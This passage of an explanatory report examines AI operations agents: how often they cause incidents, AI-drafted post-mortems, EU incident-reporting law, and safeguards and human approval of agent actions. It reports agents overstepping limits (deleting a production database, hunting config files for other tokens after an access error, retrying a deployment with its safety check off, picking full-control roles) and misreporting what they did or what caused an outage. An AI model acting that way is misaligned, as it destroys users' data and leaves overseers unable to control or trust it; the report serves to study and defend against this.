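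A similar loss without an agent got hardly any attention. On 13 April, eleven days before the deletion at PocketOS, a Railway customer used the same volumeDelete operation on the wrong volume and lost a production database. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The customer wrote "I deleted the wrong one" and did not mention an AI agent. A comparison of news coverage of damage by agents and by people would have missed this case.

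How often agents have a chance to cause damage is just as uncertain, since companies do not publish how many changes their agents make or how often engineers follow the agents' advice. Suppose four incidents became public in a period when agents made between a million and a billion changes. If journalists hear of between one in ten and one in a thousand incidents, the true total is between 40 and 4,000. The accident rate could then be anything from one in 25 million changes to one in 250.

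Public databases of AI incidents inherit these problems because they collect news reports. The AI Incident Database entry on Meta relies on one article and dates the incident to 18 March, although that article places the exposure in the week before. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page is more careful and records that an agent "reportedly" deleted PocketOS's database. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", which became out of date when Railway recovered the data.

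The people who maintain the databases also have to decide what counts as an AI accident. The Cost Explorer incident was an ordinary permission error if Amazon is right that Kiro's involvement was a coincidence, but an AI accident if the Financial Times is right. There are so few public cases that reclassifying one noticeably changes the total. More cases next year would not prove that agents had become less reliable, because companies may be using them for more work.

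A useful rate would have to come from the companies' own records. They would need to log every production change, whether a person or an agent made it, whose advice it followed and whether it did harm. They would also need the same figures for engineers working without AI, for comparison. Even a cloud provider cannot easily reconstruct this information afterwards. Railway knows how many volumes its customers delete, but a request from an agent using a token that its owner created for a script looks like any other.

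## Post-mortems drafted by AI

A company's post-mortems hold much of what it knows about its past incidents. They explain what went wrong, assign the corrective work and let engineers who weren't there learn from the incident. *Dead Ends or Data Goldmines?* (Kolesnikov, 2025) reports that the online fashion retailer Zalando keeps an incident open until engineering leaders agree that the preventive work has made enough progress and sign off the report. Writing a post-mortem takes hours that tired engineers would rather spend on something else, so it is an obvious job to give to an AI agent.

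### From chat and alerts to a draft

A draft starts from material that the incident has already produced. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, built an early drafting feature, which Le, Pieper and McGarvey (2024), in *How we optimized LLM use for cost, quality, and safety*, describe roughly as follows:

1. Software collects the alerts, the graphs, the fields that responders filled in (such as the effect on customers) and the discussion in Slack.
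2. It replaces suspected passwords and other secrets with placeholders, and restores them after the model has finished.
3. Models write the sections of the report in parallel, each with its own instructions. Working in parallel cut the time for a draft from over 12 minutes to under one.
4. Sections written in parallel tend to repeat one another, so further calls to a model remove duplicates and check facts.
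5. The engineer gets a draft that marks the AI-written passages and cites sources, such as a Slack message, for important claims.

Datadog asked engineers to compare AI-drafted post-mortems with the reports they had written themselves on the same incidents. The drafts gave a good account of exact events that the logs supported. The engineers' reports had better descriptions of the surrounding infrastructure, on which the model had no data, and of what to do next. The model also had trouble with outdated chat messages. For example, it might keep an early statement that the incident affected all regions, although someone had later established that only customers connected to US West had lost data.

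Datadog used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A current operations agent can also draw on deployments, code changes and its own investigation, so it has much more information about the system. But if it misdiagnosed the incident, its draft will start from that error. Palcuie says Claude's drafts at Anthropic are 80% of the story and weakest on causes, which suggests that newer models still fall short.

### An invented draft that blames the release

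Suppose the payment service from the first section fails. At 13:10 the team releases the version with the unlimited cache. At 13:25 an alert about memory use appears in the team's chat channel, but nobody responds. At 14:05 the checkout alert pages the on-call engineer, who rolls back the release at 14:20. The queues are back to normal at 14:45. An agent drafts the post-mortem, and an engineer improves it after talking to two colleagues. Both versions contain the same, correct timeline.

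| | The agent's draft | The engineer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Why the service failed | The 13:10 release added a cache without a size limit | The same |
| Why testing missed it | Not covered | The load test ran for ten minutes, but the cache took almost an hour to fill the memory |
| Why nobody acted sooner | Not covered | The memory alert had also fired after each of the last nine releases, always without cause, so the team had stopped reading it |
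| Corrective work | Limit the cache | Limit the cache, run the load test for two hours, and fix the alert so that it can page the on-call engineer |

Every sentence in the agent's draft is true, and a manager who read only the draft would probably approve it. But the one fix it includes only prevents memory leaks from this cache. A longer test and a reliable alert would also catch the next memory leak, whatever its cause, and the alert would have given the team 40 minutes' warning in this outage.

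The agent could have found the alert's history in the monitoring system and the length of the load test in a configuration file. But a test that nobody ran leaves no entry in the logs, so the agent has to think of looking for it. Nobody had written down the team's reason for ignoring the alert until the engineer asked.

### Two years of post-mortems at Zalando

Zalando used language models to read post-mortems that its engineers had already written. Reading a post-mortem should be easier than drafting one, because the explanation is already in the text, so the models' mistakes in reading suggest that they could make mistakes in drafting too.

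The team wanted to know why the company's databases and storage services kept failing. Thoughtfully reading one post-mortem takes 15 to 20 minutes, so a thousand would take 250 to 330 hours. The team first tried NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about documents. It cut the time to about five minutes per report, but it invented content and lost the context of incidents, so reviewers had to check it closely. Zalando then built a pipeline in which each stage has one task:

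1. The first stage summarises each post-mortem under five headings: the issue, root causes, impact, resolution and preventive actions. Its instructions forbid guessing and require it to state when information is missing.
2. The second names a technology only if the summary explicitly connects it to the cause or impact.
3. The third writes a digest of at most five sentences on the part that the technology played.
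4. The fourth reads all the digests together and writes one page on recurring kinds of failure.
5. The last combines these patterns with the original post-mortems to suggest where the company should invest.

In one incident, every write to the database DynamoDB failed after a team upgraded a library for connecting to Amazon's services. The digest correctly explained that DynamoDB was working normally and that the new library was incompatible with an older component.

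While developing the pipeline, the team checked all the output. Reviewers compared digests with the original post-mortems and voted each digest up or down, and the team used the votes to improve its prompts and choose models. Later it checked only a random 10% to 20% of the summaries in each batch. People still edit the final report.

Kolesnikov reports that early versions, built on small models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, invented content in up to 40% of cases. In one case, a model described a DynamoDB incident that had never happened, because the title of a linked playbook mentioned DynamoDB. Stricter prompts and human review brought the rate below 15%, and it became negligible after the team moved to a larger model.

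Wrong attribution was harder to remove. A model would confidently explain how a technology had contributed to an incident when the report had only mentioned that technology. This still happened in about 10% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, even though the prompts included examples of the mistake.

An error rate of 10% can distort the totals by much more than 10%. Suppose 200 post-mortems mention Amazon's storage service S3, which contributed to 40 of the incidents. If the model correctly identifies all 40 but also attributes 10% of the other 160 to S3, it adds 16 false cases, and 29% of the 56 incidents it attributes to S3 are wrong. A random sample of 10% to 20% of the post-mortems would include only two or three of the false cases, which is enough to show that the problem exists but too few to correct the count.

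Still, the pipeline cut the analysis from days to hours and showed that most of the S3 incidents came from configuration mistakes. Zalando responded with automatic checks of configuration changes, which Kolesnikov credits with preventing 25% of later datastore incidents, though he doesn't explain how he arrived at that number. The analysis was poor for technologies Zalando had built itself, which a general model has little information about.

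Kolesnikov concludes that several simple stages with readable output work better than one large prompt, because people can check each stage and see where an error began. However, the reviewers compared the digests with the post-mortems, not with the incidents. If the engineers had missed the ignored alert in the payment incident, a faithful digest would have omitted it too.

### Which facts a model extracts reliably

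Zalando's team never got reliable figures, such as lost sales, affected customers or repair times, from its post-mortems, so it takes them from a separate incident database. Chu, Ilager and colleagues tested this kind of extraction in *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (2026). They labelled 460 public reports from AWS, Azure and Google Cloud (GCP) by hand and gave them to six models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the range of scores across the six models when the prompt included worked examples. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the label exactly.

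| Field | AWS | Azure | GCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the service | 100% | 53–67% | 86–90% |
| Start time | 91–96% | 95–100% | 37–55% |
| End time | 86–89% | 94–97% | 44–88% |
| Type of service | 68–91% | 59–67% | 41–68% |
| Type of root cause | not tested | 63–74% | not tested |

The same model can identify incident start times almost perfectly in one company's reports and get about half of them wrong in another's, so companies should test a model on their own reports before trusting it with a timeline. A wrong start time also makes the calculated time to recovery wrong.

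Only Azure's reports were detailed enough to test the models on root causes. The reports already explained the cause, so the models only had to categorize it, not diagnose it. They still chose a different category from the researchers in at least a quarter of the reports. Some of these answers may have been defensible, because real incidents don't always fit one category. More expensive models were not consistently better. On Azure's reports, the small Gemini 2.0 Flash had a higher average than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

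### Google's summaries of security incidents

One of the first favourable results came from Google (2024), whose security teams summarise incidents for executives and other teams. Staff rated 50 summaries written by people and 50 written by a model, without knowing which were which, and gave the model's summaries ratings 10% higher. In a sample of 300, starting from the model's draft cut writing time by 51%. For the longer updates to executives, it cut writing time by 53%.

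When an incident's record was very short, the model invented most of the summary. Google's software therefore doesn't call the model for records of under 200 tokens, and a person must review every draft.

Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, with 18 of Google's security analysts and 50 past incidents. The analysts read the full record of an incident, then chose between the original summary and one from Gemini 1.5 Flash. This time they preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. They complained of missing details in 35% of the comparisons and of factual errors by the model in 42%. One of the model's summaries included a claim, found nowhere in the record, that the owner of a hacked project was working to improve security.

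The models and prompts may explain some of the difference from 2024, but so may whether the reviewers had read the records. An analyst who has just read the record can notice an invented fact, while other readers can judge only whether a summary is clear and plausible. Google doesn't say whether the reviewers in its first trial had read the records.

The model was more useful as an assistant. When analysts edited its drafts, two colleagues who had not taken part earlier preferred the edited versions to the original summaries in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%). This probably overstates the benefit, because the original authors had been doing their normal work, perhaps under pressure, while the editors were taking part in an experiment. It would have been fairer to compare the edited drafts with the 67 summaries the analysts wrote from scratch in the same experiment.

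The time saving also nearly disappeared. Analysts took an average of 250 seconds to edit a draft and 310 to write a summary themselves, a difference that could be due to chance. They had to understand each incident first, which may have taken most of the time in both cases. The summaries were also only two or three sentences long, and a model can do far more useful work, and make far more mistakes, in a post-mortem.

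### What engineers learn by writing

In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*, Lorin Hochstein (2026), an engineer who blogs about incidents, objects even to AI drafts that read well. He has no problem with using a model to gather material, but he wants engineers to write the report themselves, because people often discover that they don't understand something only when they try to explain it. If a model writes the explanation, nobody has to work out whether it fits the evidence. The model may invent a connection between two systems or miss a real one, and an engineer who used it to save effort is unlikely to check it carefully.

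He considers AI-written reports more dangerous than AI-written code or diagnoses, because tests can expose bad code and a wrong diagnosis won't help end the incident, whereas nothing obvious happens when a report is wrong. He is too optimistic about diagnoses. Adding servers after a cache loss could stop the errors but leave the wrong diagnosis uncorrected. Human reports have the same weakness. Le and colleagues were often unsure whether the engineer's report or the model's draft was closer to what had happened.

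But his main argument is about the writer, and it would apply even if the draft were correct. Hochstein argues elsewhere, in *Synthesis is harder than analysis*, that engineers who understand how the parts of a system interact are better at resolving difficult incidents. In the payment example, the engineer who asked about the ignored alert also learned how the team treats its alerts, which could help in an incident unrelated to caches. One analyst in Kramer and colleagues' study found writing summaries "incredibly valuable" because it made the analyst check that every initial question had an answer.

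The usual argument for AI drafts is that they leave more time for thinking. incident.io, which sells a drafting tool, makes this case in *What does using AI for post-mortems actually mean?*. The company wants AI to handle compression, which turns a messy chat and scattered alerts into something readable, and people to handle synthesis, which means working out why the incident happened and what to change. Engineers are often exhausted after an incident, and incident.io points out that the preparatory work often doesn't get done. A team that would otherwise write nothing may well learn more from a draft.

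Hochstein also accepts help with the preparation, so the two sides differ over whether the agent should write the first version of the explanation. incident.io's reply holds only if engineers spend the time they save on analysis, and neither Google's trial nor Kramer and colleagues' study measured how they used that time. An engineer who has already read that the release caused the outage may also find it harder to think of the load test. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent assemble the timeline and have an engineer write down the causes before seeing the agent's version. The agent can then look for gaps in the engineer's account.

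A company could settle much of this with an experiment that randomly assigns incidents to three groups. Engineers would write the report from scratch in one group, receive only a timeline in another, and edit a full draft in the third. Some weeks later, each engineer would diagnose a related fault on a test system. If Hochstein is right, the engineers who edited full drafts should do worst. If incident.io is right, those given a timeline, and perhaps those given a full draft, should do at least as well as those who started from scratch. The company would need about 90 results per group to reliably detect a difference between 50% of engineers finding the fault in one group and 70% in another.

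The experiment should also test whether editors catch mistakes. Researchers could insert an error, such as an invented connection between two services, into some drafts about old incidents and count how many editors remove it. Independent reviewers with access to the logs could then judge whether each report includes the contributing causes.

The number of completed action items would be a poor measure. Great Circle's *The incident metrics mirage* (2026) warns that when a company sets a target for this number, people write easy action items instead of hard ones. A model can easily list small tasks that people will complete, such as limiting a cache, and leave out harder work such as redesigning the alerts.

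### When the agent took part in the incident

If an agent investigated an outage or tried to repair it, its actions belong in the post-mortem, because they may have prolonged the outage or even caused it. Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent's actions add another way for a service to fail, and that its hypotheses, tool calls and approvals become part of the operational record.

The agent should not be the only source for that record. In its closing report on the missing storage classes, STRATUS named a healthy service as the cause, and the agent at PocketOS misstated which rule it had broken.

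The timeline of changes should therefore come from logs that the agent cannot edit, such as the cloud provider's audit log, the deployment system and the records of who approved what. Software can compare these logs with the draft. If *L* is the set of actions in the logs and *C* is the set that the draft mentions, then

$$\text{omitted} = L \setminus C, \qquad \text{unsupported} = C \setminus L$$

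Suppose the logs show two restarts and a rollback, but the draft omits the second restart and includes a check of the backups that no log supports. An engineer would have to resolve both points before accepting the report.

This comparison has limits. If the agent used an engineer's credentials, the audit log may show only the engineer's name, so each agent should have its own account. Logs also show what the agent did but not why. As at PocketOS, text the agent wrote before acting is better evidence of its reasons than a later explanation, though the earlier text may also be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues recommend separating observed facts, each with a source and a time, from the agent's inferences. In a post-mortem, "the agent restarted the service at 14:12" would be a fact, and "the restart restored the service" would be an inference that needs its own evidence.

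### Unverified drafts in the next investigation

Companies reuse post-mortems when investigating new incidents. incident.io's product brings up past incidents as context for new ones, and other agents search old reports for likely causes and repairs. If one of those reports is an unverified draft, the next investigation may start from an old mistake, which is also a risk with the file of lessons that Claude keeps for Malhotra's team. At Zalando, a single word in a playbook's title led a small model to invent an incident, and a paragraph that blames the wrong service could be far more convincing.

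The error can also reinforce itself. If a second draft repeats the first draft's mistake, a third investigation will find two reports that appear to agree. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each investigation consults the latest report on a similar incident. Let $e_0$ be the chance that the agent gets the cause wrong when the earlier report is correct, and *m* the chance that a wrong report misleads an agent that would otherwise have been right. Over many incidents, the share of wrong reports settles at

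$$e = \frac{e_0}{1-(1-e_0)\,m}$$

With $e_0$ = 10% and *m* = 50%, about 18% of reports end up wrong. If engineers correct half of the wrong reports before storing them, the share that agents get wrong falls to about 13%, and about half of those errors remain in the archive. These numbers are invented, and a real agent would consult more than one report and look at fresh evidence, but the example shows why checking reports matters more when a company reuses them.

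A company can lower the risk by storing drafts separately and letting agents search only the reports that a named person has verified. Each report should keep links to the evidence so that an engineer or agent can check old claims. Datadog marks AI-written text in its editor, but the marks help the next investigator only if they remain when someone copies the text into the company's wiki.

### Reports to regulators in the EU

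Some incident reports are required by law. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to report major incidents in their computer systems. NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity, requires companies in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure to report significant incidents. Both laws can cover ordinary outages as well as attacks. Financial companies covered by DORA follow its reporting rules instead of those in NIS2.

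*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* sets the content and time limits for the three reports under DORA. Article 23 of NIS2 sets out similar reporting stages, which member states put into national law.

| | DORA | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
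| Second report | Within 72 hours of the first notice | Within 72 hours of learning of the incident |
| Final report | Within a month of the latest version of the second report | Within a month of the second report |
| Cause, in the final report | The root cause | The type of threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident |

Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* reproduces the limits for the first notice, which is due within four hours of classifying an outage as major and within 24 hours of learning of it. A bank that learns of an outage at 09:00 on Monday and classifies it as major at 15:00 must send the notice by 19:00. If it needs until 07:00 on Tuesday to classify the outage, it has only two hours to send the notice, because the 24-hour limit expires at 09:00.

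Google's model invented the most when it had little to summarise. The record of an incident is shortest when a report is due within hours, which is also when an AI draft is most tempting. The first notice under DORA doesn't have to explain the root cause, so a company has no reason to include an agent's early guess about it. Regulators also ask for the kind of figures that Zalando could not extract reliably, such as how many customers were affected. A company should take these from its databases and have a person check them.

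According to the reporting rules as reproduced by Glama, a bank may submit two or all three reports together once normal business has resumed or the root-cause analysis is complete, provided it meets the deadlines. An agent that quickly and confidently names a cause could make an unfinished analysis look complete. In the payment incident, the draft that listed only the release as a cause could have gone to the regulator the same afternoon, before anyone had asked about the alert.

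The European Commission has proposed a single entry point for these reports, so that a company would not have to report the same incident separately under several laws. The proposal would keep the existing NIS2 deadlines, according to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis by the law firm Kennedys.

Neither DORA nor NIS2 makes an exception for AI-written text, and both apply separately from the EU AI Act. Article 19 of DORA lets a financial company outsource its reporting, but the company remains fully responsible for it. Article 5 makes the company's management body ultimately responsible for managing technology risk. Under NIS2, a large company in a critical sector that breaches its reporting duties can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Reporting a cause that later turns out to be wrong is not automatically a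 breach, since NIS2 requires only the probable cause. But a company that sent its regulator an unchecked AI draft would have to defend it as its own report, and any claim against the AI's vendor would depend on their contract.

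## Which safeguards work, and when a person must approve

A company is responsible for its agent's repairs, just as it is for the agent's reports. Before granting write access, it has to decide which changes the agent can make and which of those should require an engineer's approval.

The cheapest safeguard is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "never delete production data". The model reads this sentence along with everything else in its context, and it makes a deletion less likely. A permission check is different because it runs in separate software, which refuses the request whatever the model has written. Suppose an instruction cuts the chance of a forbidden deletion to one in 10,000 per task, and the agent performs 20,000 tasks a year. The chance of at least one deletion in that year is still

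$$1-(1-0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx 0.86$$

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of agents doing more than they were asked. One agent attempted migrations on a production database. Another got an access error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, much as Cursor's agent did at PocketOS. A third retried a failed deployment with the safety check switched off. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had also seen agents stay within their permissions but do more than the task required. When a request is refused, agents look for another way to do the same thing, so a block helps only if it covers those alternatives too.

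Instructions are still useful for what permissions can't express, such as which of two safe repairs to try first. Telemetry can contain hostile text, so the software around an agent must never treat it as instructions.

### Eight controls and five cases

The table applies eight technical controls to three real incidents, to Claude's habit of mistaking a lost cache for a rush of users, and to the last step of the invented order-number migration. Nobody has rerun these cases, so the entries are judgments about what each control would have done. The Cost Explorer entries assume that Kiro deleted the environment, as the Financial Times reported. The table omits Amazon's shop because the company has not published what its engineer changed.

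| Control | PocketOS | Cost Explorer | Advice at Meta | Adding servers after a cache loss | Dropping the old column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Prevents it | Prevents it | Helps only if the employee's access is narrower too | Can only cap the number of servers | Prevents it |
| Separate read and write tools | Helps only if the agent can't send its own web requests | No, Kiro had write access | Helps if posting counts as writing | Leaves the decision to an engineer | No, if the agent has the write tool |
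| Deletion protection and isolated backups | Prevents or repairs it | Probably prevents it | No | No | Backup lacks the newest orders |
| Dry run | Helps if it names the production database | Perhaps | Helps if it shows who gains access | No | Helps if it warns of the loss |
| Limited first release | No, there was one database | Limits it to one region | Exposes less data | Might show that servers don't help | No |
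| Recovery checks | Too late | Too late | Help if they test who has access | Help if they include the hit rate | No, the shop still works |
| Automatic rollback | No | Unlikely | Ends the access but not the exposure | Removes the servers but leaves the cache broken | No |
| Stop switch | No, it was one request | Unknown | No, the agent had finished | No | No, it is one command |

The controls that act before a change help most in the two deletion cases. None of the eight controls reliably handles the lost cache case, where the agent makes a permitted and fairly harmless change for the wrong reason.

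A credential should cover one kind of operation on one set of resources, and it should expire. Agents may choose broader access than they need. In a case that Anthropic reports from its own offices, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full control of the account. Zhao and colleagues propose keeping credentials out of the model's context. A broker, a program between the agent and the cloud platform, checks each request before adding the credential. The company must also remove stray tokens from files the agent can read, because the agent could use them to bypass the broker.

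The broker also lets a company separate tools by what they can change. Zhao and colleagues suggest three classes. In the payment incident, looking up memory use is a read, running a health check is a test, and rolling back the release is a write. Reads are the default, and writes need stricter controls. A general command line prevents this separation, because the same tool can print a log or erase a disk. The company must also classify the tools sensibly. At Meta, posting on the forum should have counted as a write.

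With deletion protection, the platform either refuses to delete data until someone removes the protection in a separate step, or keeps deleted data for a while, as Railway now does for 48 hours. An isolated backup is stored in a different account, where the agent's credentials don't work. Neither is much use unless engineers have practised restoring the data, because the service stays down if nobody can find the copy in an emergency.

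A dry run shows what a command would do without carrying it out. Kubernetes, for example, can check a change and return the resulting configuration without saving it. Dry runs address a weakness that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found in approval prompts, which show commands rather than their effects. An engineer who approves the command "python3 setup.py" is approving whatever that script contains. At PocketOS, a preview could have listed the production database and its backups. A person or an automatic rule would still have had to act on it.

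In a limited first release, also called a canary, the agent changes a small part of the system and compares it with the rest. If the payment service runs on 50 machines, the agent could roll back one and watch whether memory levels off there while it keeps climbing on the other 49. This limits the harm and tests the diagnosis. It doesn't work for a change that can't be divided, such as deleting the only database.

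After the change, software has to check whether the service recovered. Zhao and colleagues warn that a successful reply from the platform's interface doesn't show this. The checks also need to run for long enough to catch a problem that returns slowly. In the payment incident, the cache took almost an hour to fill the memory, so a check five minutes after a restart would pass. If a check fails, automatic rollback can reverse the change, but it has the same limits that the migration exposed in STRATUS's approach.

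A stop switch is meant to interrupt a series of bad actions. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), operations engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. The switch should revoke the agent's credentials from outside the agent and cancel any queued commands, because the agent may not follow an instruction to stop. The switch can also be automatic. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a second model to check risky actions, goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Engineers need to know where stopping is safe, since a half-finished repair may leave the system in a worse state than before the repair or after its completion.

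### When approval is worth the delay

An engineer's approval takes time, and during an outage customers wait too. Let *d* be the delay in minutes that approval adds to every action, and *p* the probability that the agent's action is right. Let *h* be the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and *c* the minutes of disruption that a wrong action causes. A share 1 − *p* of actions are wrong, the reviewer catches a share *h* of those, and each catch saves *c* minutes. Approval is therefore worth its delay when

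$$(1-p)\,h\,c > d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c > \frac{d}{(1-p)\,h}$$

The table shows how many minutes approval saves per action, on average, for three values of *h*, assuming a delay of 10 minutes and an agent that is right 90% of the time.

| Cost of a wrong action | *h* = 0.5 | *h* = 0.136 | *h* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes (a needless restart) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 30 hours (a lost database) | 90 | 24 | 9 |
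| Break-even cost | 200 minutes | 735 minutes | 2,000 minutes |

If the reviewer catches half of the wrong actions, approval isn't worth it for the restart, because it takes 10 minutes and saves one on average. It is clearly worth it for the 30-hour loss. If the reviewer catches only 5%, approval isn't worth it even for the 30-hour loss, because it takes 10 minutes and saves nine. It would just be worth it for a two-day outage, which is closer to what PocketOS went through.

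This calculation doesn't work for permanent data loss or for private data that someone has already read, because no number of minutes can undo either one. An average over many actions also doesn't help a company that a single loss could put out of business. A person should approve every action that could cause such a loss, whatever the formula gives. But a reviewer who misses most mistakes is weak protection, so the company should first try to remove the agent's permission to take the action or make the loss recoverable.

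Better technical controls lower *c* and can make approval unnecessary. If Crane could have started Railway's 30-minute recovery himself, PocketOS might have lost an hour to the deletion, well under the break-even point of 200 minutes.

The harm from delay, *d*, also varies. Dropping the old column in the migration can wait until morning without inconveniencing anyone, so *d* is close to zero and approval is worthwhile even with a mediocre reviewer. Many irreversible actions are like this. The hard cases are repairs that are both urgent and irreversible, such as deleting old backups to free a full disk. Some failures develop too fast for anyone to approve a repair. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if such a response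 is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

So far the calculation treats *h* as fixed, but *h* depends on how often the agent asks. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that every request reduces, so a system that asks more often can be less safe. This is a mathematical model, not a study of people, but the effect could be large. Suppose an agent, again right 90% of the time, takes 100 actions a day. Five of them could each cause a 30-hour loss, and the rest could each waste 20 minutes.

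- If it asks about only the five, and the engineer catches half of the wrong ones, approval costs 50 minutes and saves 450.
- If it asks about all 100, and the tired engineer catches 5%, approval costs 1,000 minutes and saves about 55.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in its response to a US government consultation, argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. The calculation supports this for high-impact actions. Uncertain actions are harder to identify, because an agent can be confident and wrong, as Claude was about the cache.

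### Why reviewers miss mistakes

The middle column of the table uses a measured value. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work with Claude in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, so the pessimistic column is plausible.

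The testers were not working on their own systems and had little to lose. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing these prompts with an automated check. An engineer responsible for the payment database may well catch more than 13.6%. But 50% is optimistic for someone who has just woken up and already approved dozens of requests.

One reason for the low rate is approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop reading them. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. This suggests that engineers engage more with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones, though they may also reject a plan simply because they prefer a different one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users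 had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information to judge the request.

Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own view. A prompt that asks a person to approve a restart and lists the evidence for it has this effect.

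*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people reviewing code written by AI agents over seven months and compared each person's earlier and later reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the reviewers' first and latest reviews. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell meanwhile, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had improved. Even if they had, fewer comments could mean that reviewers are less likely to notice the mistakes that remain.

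The slowest effect is the loss of skill. Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the practice operators need to take over, which they must do when something is already wrong and the work demands more skill than usual. They also lack up-to-date knowledge of what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An on-call engineer woken by an agent's request has only the agent's summary.

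Having a person watch the agent instead doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log didn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also saw a contradiction in asking a person to check a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than that person. The contradiction is weaker for today's operations agents, since good engineers can still notice causes that agents miss, but it will grow as agents improve.

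Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing is now happening to people who oversee AI agents. Their position paper draws on research from many fields, but nobody seems to have directly measured skill loss among on-call engineers. Bainbridge's argument still fits Palcuie's concern about juniors who never get to practise on easy incidents.

### How to make approval worth more

Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies for these problems. One is to have engineers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This raises *h*, but it also takes time, which raises *d*. If it adds five minutes but raises the catch rate from 13.6% to 50%, the break-even point falls from 735 minutes to 300. It would be worthwhile for a database deletion, but not for a restart.

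They also suggest planting known errors among the agent's requests to find out whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a computer if the company makes it fail more often to keep them alert. The two positions are compatible if the company tells engineers that some requests are tests and makes sure that a test request can never run. The tests would also let the company measure its own value of *h*, which few companies can know today.

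Reviewing related actions together should reduce fatigue, because an engineer can judge a whole repair plan at once instead of ten commands separately. Prompts could also show whether an action can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests. Mitchell and colleagues would separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits from a quick approval. At night, the on-call engineer benefits because they can go back to sleep sooner, so an irreversible change may need a second person's approval.

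Bainbridge recommended that operators maintain their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or by practising on a simulator if that is impossible. An operations team could handle some easy incidents without the agent and rehearse harder ones on a test system with injected faults. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she thought that training should teach general strategies for finding causes. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a system that compensates for a fault can hide it until nobody can control it, as an agent does when it restarts a leaking service every night.

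A company can instead have software review the commands, which adds very little delay. In the same experiment, Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers had refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 it let through, so in this test, at least, having a person review the commands that passed the automated check would have added little protection.

The check is weaker on real cases. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions, mostly because it treated a vague request from the user as permission. The check has since stopped Claude from killing processes across about 2,000 programs on the company's own systems. But it tests only whether an action is dangerous and whether the user allowed it. It doesn't test whether the diagnosis behind the action is right, so it would probably let an agent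 add servers after a cache loss. Its *h* for wrong repairs could therefore be much lower than 89%.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is consistent with its own experiment, because carefully reviewing one important change is very different from answering the 51st prompt in a session. The automated check should handle routine actions, so that engineers have time for the few that need careful review.

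### From replay to bounded autonomy

A company can't know *p* when it first installs an agent, so Zhao and colleagues recommend raising its authority in stages. They would start with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. For rollbacks of the payment service, the stages could look like this:

1. In replay, the agent works on past incidents. The team compares its answers with those of simpler tools and with what the engineers did, and records how long it took and how often it admitted that it didn't know.
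2. In shadow operation, it investigates live incidents and records which release it would roll back, but has no write access. This removes the hindsight in replay, though it can't show what the agent's rollback would have done.
3. In supervised action, it prepares the rollback with a preview, an engineer approves it, and software checks the recovery and reverses the change if necessary.
4. In bounded autonomy, it performs this one kind of rollback alone, first on a few machines. New kinds of incident still go to a person, and the stop switch remains in place.

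The number of successes required before the last stage depends on what a mistake would cost. If an agent proposes *n* rollbacks and none is wrong, the true error rate could, with 95% confidence, still be as high as about

$$1-p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$
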